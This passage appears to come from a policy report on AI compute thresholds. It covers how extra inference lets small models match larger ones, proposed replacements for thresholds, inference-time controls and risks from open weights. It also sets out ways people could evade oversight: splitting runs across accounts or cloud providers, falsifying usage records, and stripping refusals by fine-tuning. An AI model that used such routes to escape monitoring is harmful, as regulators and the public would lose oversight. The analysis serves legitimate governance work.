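- Some FLOP add more capability than others. o1 at high effort scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, although its reasoning training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.
- Developers also use compute outside the usual stages, for instance to train a teacher model or a reward model, which grades practice attempts during reinforcement learning.
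- A deployed model's abilities depend partly on its tools and its token budget, which the total leaves out.

The GPQA comparison somewhat exaggerates the first problem. The gains it attributes to reasoning training also required more tokens per question, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. Epoch AI also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. As reasoning training's share of training compute grows, the legal count will include more of the compute behind reasoning ability, though it will still weight every FLOP equally.

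Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training compute a developer could save by four routes. They wrote before the European Commission published its guidelines, which have closed some of the gaps:

| Route | Estimated effect | Under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | General abilities improve measurably once fine-tuning reaches about 15% of the original compute | The same developer must include it |
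| Learning from another model | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The teacher's private output counts, but its training does not |
| Adding parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76% less training compute | Both rounds of training count, but the saving remains |
| Using more inference | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times the inference | Not included |

They thought the last route could go further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

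Ord's example of this route is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every current threshold. By using 10,000 times more inference compute, it performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above all of them. OpenAI has shown that running a model for that long is at least technically possible. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a preview of o3 had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that a child could do in minutes.

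A regulator who looked only at a company's total compute would not notice such a run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and its staff then have the model generate a billion tokens to answer one question, a million times the usual 1,000. By the two rules of thumb, the answer takes about one thirty-thousandth as much compute as training did, and it adds as much to the company's total as a million ordinary questions.

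### How far longer reasoning can lift a smaller model

Ruiloba Portilla's data imply that a model needs 14 to 25 times as many tokens for each tenfold cut in training compute, or about 3,000 to 16,000 times as many for three such cuts. This roughly agrees with Ord's figure of 10,000. But the data cover only one tenfold cut, at one score on one test, so extending them to three cuts is a guess. Ord's own rule, that ten times the inference is worth three to ten times the pretraining, implies that three cuts could require anywhere from 1,000 to about 2 million times as much inference.

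Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless thinks the data slightly undermine Ord's example. That conclusion has to rest on the plateaus, because the exchange rate stops mattering if scores no longer improve after a few hundredfold increase in tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect most abilities to level off once inference reaches 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount. They estimate that a 10²⁴ model could then perform like a 10²⁶ one. That falls short of Ord's example but is still ten times the EU threshold, so plateaus alone do not make the threshold a reliable filter.

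Performance also plateaus less reliably in hacking, where a model that oversight misses could do serious damage. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent. There was no plateau, and the operator needed no special skill.

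But those models were at or near the frontier when their developers released them, and the token budget rose only tenfold. In its work with Irregular, AISI found signs that models differ in how well they can use a large budget. None of these experiments gave a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP 10,000 times its usual tokens, so Ord's example remains untested.

Models trained with a lot of compute also gain from longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and in AISI's tests, newer models gained the most from large budgets. If everyone can buy more reasoning, the models trained with the most compute should mostly remain the most capable.

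How reassuring that is depends on what the regulator is looking for. The EU is looking for the most advanced models, and training compute is still a reasonable way to find them. Someone worried about a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a hospital's network, needs to find every model that reaches it. More models below the compute threshold will reach that level as training methods improve and users buy more reasoning, even if the frontier moves further ahead.

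Ord concludes that regulators do not need to abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still require a lot of training compute. Epoch AI agrees that thresholds still have advantages, because developers allocate the compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and companies can be compared. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord had been more pessimistic and doubted that anyone could solve the problem for pretraining thresholds.

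Inference used during training probably counts towards the EU total, so it does not weaken the filter in the same way. The filter is therefore most likely to miss small models trained with the help of a larger one, and older models that someone runs for an unusually long time.

### Who could pay for it

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 per million tokens to run. To match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, it needs 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, and its performance never plateaus.

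| Task | Tokens for the 10²⁷ model | Tokens for the 10²⁴ model | Cost with the 10²⁴ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 1,000 | 3 to 16 million | $3 to $16 |
| Hard problem | 10,000 | 30 to 160 million | $30 to $160 |
| Long agent job | 1 million | 3 to 16 billion | $3,000 to $16,000 |

At the rate that Pistillo and Villalobos give for mathematics and coding, the hard problem would cost at least $1,000.

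A company with millions of customers would do better to train the larger model. Training with 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.1 billion at $2 per H100-hour. Running the smaller model costs $30 to $160 per hard problem, which adds up to the same amount after 7 to 37 million problems. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise note that using extra inference to avoid the law may be uneconomic for developers. Mass-market products will therefore tend to come from models above the threshold.

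The threshold is much less effective against users with only a few tasks. With $1 million, a criminal group, an intelligence agency or a developer's own research team could pay to run a model on 6,000 to 33,000 hard problems, or on 60 to 330 long jobs.

A user who gives a model below the threshold a huge token budget is limited more by time than by money. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 30 million tokens takes three and a half days, and one of 3 billion takes almost a year. The user would have to run many attempts in parallel and then find the one that worked. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps very little when feedback is slow or missing. An attacker can try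 thousands of exploits on a copy of the target's software. Biology has no test that quick, so a model below the threshold with a huge token budget is mainly a hacking risk.

### What could replace or supplement the threshold

In a review that California's governor commissioned, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called thresholds imperfect but necessary. They advised lawmakers to prepare for replacing the metric itself as well as changing the number. The main proposals differ in what they would catch and in how much a regulator would have to know:

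| Proposal | What it catches | Main drawback | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | The largest training runs, before they start | Covers more models every year | Planned training compute |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Models like DeepSeek-R1 | Covers many small developers | Planned compute and type of training |
| Capability trigger | Dangerous models of any size | Requires costly tests and discourages looking for danger | Test results at a large token budget |
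| Duties on the company | Everything the biggest developers do, including internal use | Misses small developers | Annual spending |
| Reporting of inference compute | Unusually long runs on a provider's service | Users can split a run between accounts | Tokens used for each task |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Customers who rent many chips | Users can split work between providers | Who is renting, and how much in total |

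#### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that developers have trained to use a lot of inference. The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1. But reasoning is now standard in frontier models and common in small ones, so it would soon apply to almost every developer. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.1 million at the prices used above, which many start-ups can afford. Ord acknowledges that a second threshold would make the rule less clear, and that clarity is its main strength.

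The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty sets separate, stricter limits for the two kinds of training. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and later training above 10²³, and require approval for runs above 10²². These limits suit an agreement meant to halt development, but they would leave a regulator who wanted only to find the riskiest models with far too many to study.

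#### Capability triggers

A law could instead place duties on any model that shows a dangerous ability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal AI standards centre to write such a definition and update it as models improve. Cohere's version would cover the models with the highest scores on a regularly updated set of tests. Ord notes that the EU could move to capability triggers under its existing Act, but California could not under SB 53.

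Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability trigger rewards developers for not testing, because only a company that finds a dangerous ability takes on new duties. Dangerous abilities can also appear partway through training, when they are hardest to measure. Test results depend on the token budget too, so a developer could stay below the trigger by testing with few tokens. The law would have to specify the budget as well as the score.

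Capability tests work better as a second route into regulation. The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP and could have done so for a model like DeepSeek-R1, but someone would first have had to test it, probably after its release.

#### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead of the model. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare this approach to financial regulation, where products change quickly and a large bank has duties because of its size. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House science office.

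This avoids most of the counting problems in the previous section. Regulators no longer need to decide whether practice attempts belong in the total, or how to count a model that keeps learning after release. Company duties can also cover dangers that no single model's FLOP count would reveal. For example, a developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows dangerous biology.

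A test based on a developer's size can miss dangerous models from small developers. A $1 billion test would miss a start-up that builds on someone else's open model, and anyone who downloads such a model and runs it for a long time. California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell yet.

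Research spending is therefore a good basis for duties that apply to the whole company, such as those on security and internal use. Rules for individual models are still needed, because smaller developers would otherwise have no duties.

#### Reporting of inference compute

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses 10¹¹ FLOP per request. Raising that to 10¹⁵ is an increase of four orders of magnitude, more than they think is useful for most abilities. They count it as three, which they treat as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute, and so would raise the model's total to 10²⁶ FLOP.

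Their baseline would also cause problems if written into law. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio has about 91 billion parameters, so by the 2N rule it uses 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer would be more than three orders of magnitude above the baseline, so under this rule the model would cross the EU threshold the first time it answered an ordinary question.

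It would be simpler to extend Caparelli Piochi's budget declarations to whole tasks, including those that developers run internally. Testers would then know what budget to use, even without an agreed exchange rate.

#### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers could check who is renting large numbers of chips, as banks check their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this as feasible in the near term. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. A customer could avoid this by dividing the work among several providers. Providers' records could also give regulators an independent way to verify the compute figures that developers report. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on those figures with no independent technical way to check them.

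The checks suit training better than inference. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. If the smaller model in the table ran as efficiently as Kimi K2.6 in Epoch AI's estimate, one GB200 rack could produce the 16 billion tokens for a long job in 11 hours, or 800 chip-hours. At a fifth of that speed, the job would take just over two days. A provider looking for training runs would have no reason to notice the job. Ord points out that inference is also easier to spread across many locations, which weakens both customer checks and export controls.

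### Controls while a model is running

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) considers what regulators could require once a model is in use. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, using product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, including records of tokens per request, limits on how fast a customer can use a model, filters on its output and ways to suspend a running service.

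A commercial basis means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, which may still fail to satisfy a regulator or stop a determined opponent. Ansari therefore rated each mechanism against opponents at three levels of ability and in four roles: developer, company running the model, user, and someone who modifies the model. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Such a state controls the data centre, the records and the software, so it can falsify whatever it reports.

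Three of the five mechanisms without a commercial basis would let an outsider verify how a provider produced an output: secure hardware that confirms which software it is running, mathematical proofs of the calculation, and hardware certificates for each output. Ansari expects the first within two or three years and thinks the other two need five to ten years of research. Until then, a regulator can demand detailed records from a cooperative company but has limited means of verifying them. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the mechanisms and gave the same score for five.

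For ordinary commercial services, per-request records are the most useful of the 15 mechanisms. They could reveal the millionfold run that is too small to notice in a company's total, unless the user divided it among many accounts. Ansari still sees a role for training-compute thresholds in finding models before release, because the 15 mechanisms work only once a model is running.

### Open and stolen weights

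Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Ord expects longer reasoning to make these models somewhat less important overall. When most of the cost was in training, releasing the weights gave users the result of an enormous amount of computing. If performance comes increasingly from inference, users have to supply much of the computing themselves, which Ord described in the 80,000 Hours interview as "bring your own compute".

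By the same reasoning, high inference costs make stealing weights less attractive to someone who wants to offer a large commercial service. The thief saves the cost of training but pays as much as the owner for every token, or more if the owner has better chips. If inference per task rises a hundredfold while training costs stay the same, the thief saves a much smaller share of the total cost.

People who need only a few results benefit from the change, because they can afford to run a weaker model for longer. The costs above suggest that this matters, although Ord wondered in the interview whether it matters much, since someone with that much computing could train their own model. One long job with the downloaded model costs at most $16,000, compared with $1.1 billion to train the larger model. Even training the small model from scratch would cost about $1.1 million.

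Most of the controls in Ansari's list also depend on a provider controlling users' access to the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own chips has no usage limit, output filter or account to suspend, and can remove the model's built-in refusals by fine-tuning it. For downloadable models, Caparelli Piochi's proposal for declaring reasoning budgets is limited to information on the published model card, because the developer cannot control how others run the model.

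If a threshold misses an open model, the mistake is harder to correct than with a closed model, because a closed model's developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. This is a good reason to apply a lower compute threshold to models whose developers plan to publish the weights, even if a lower threshold for all reasoning models would cover too many. Before release, the developer would have to test the model with the largest token budget a well-funded attacker could afford, plus a margin for cheaper chips, since people will still be able to run the model years later.
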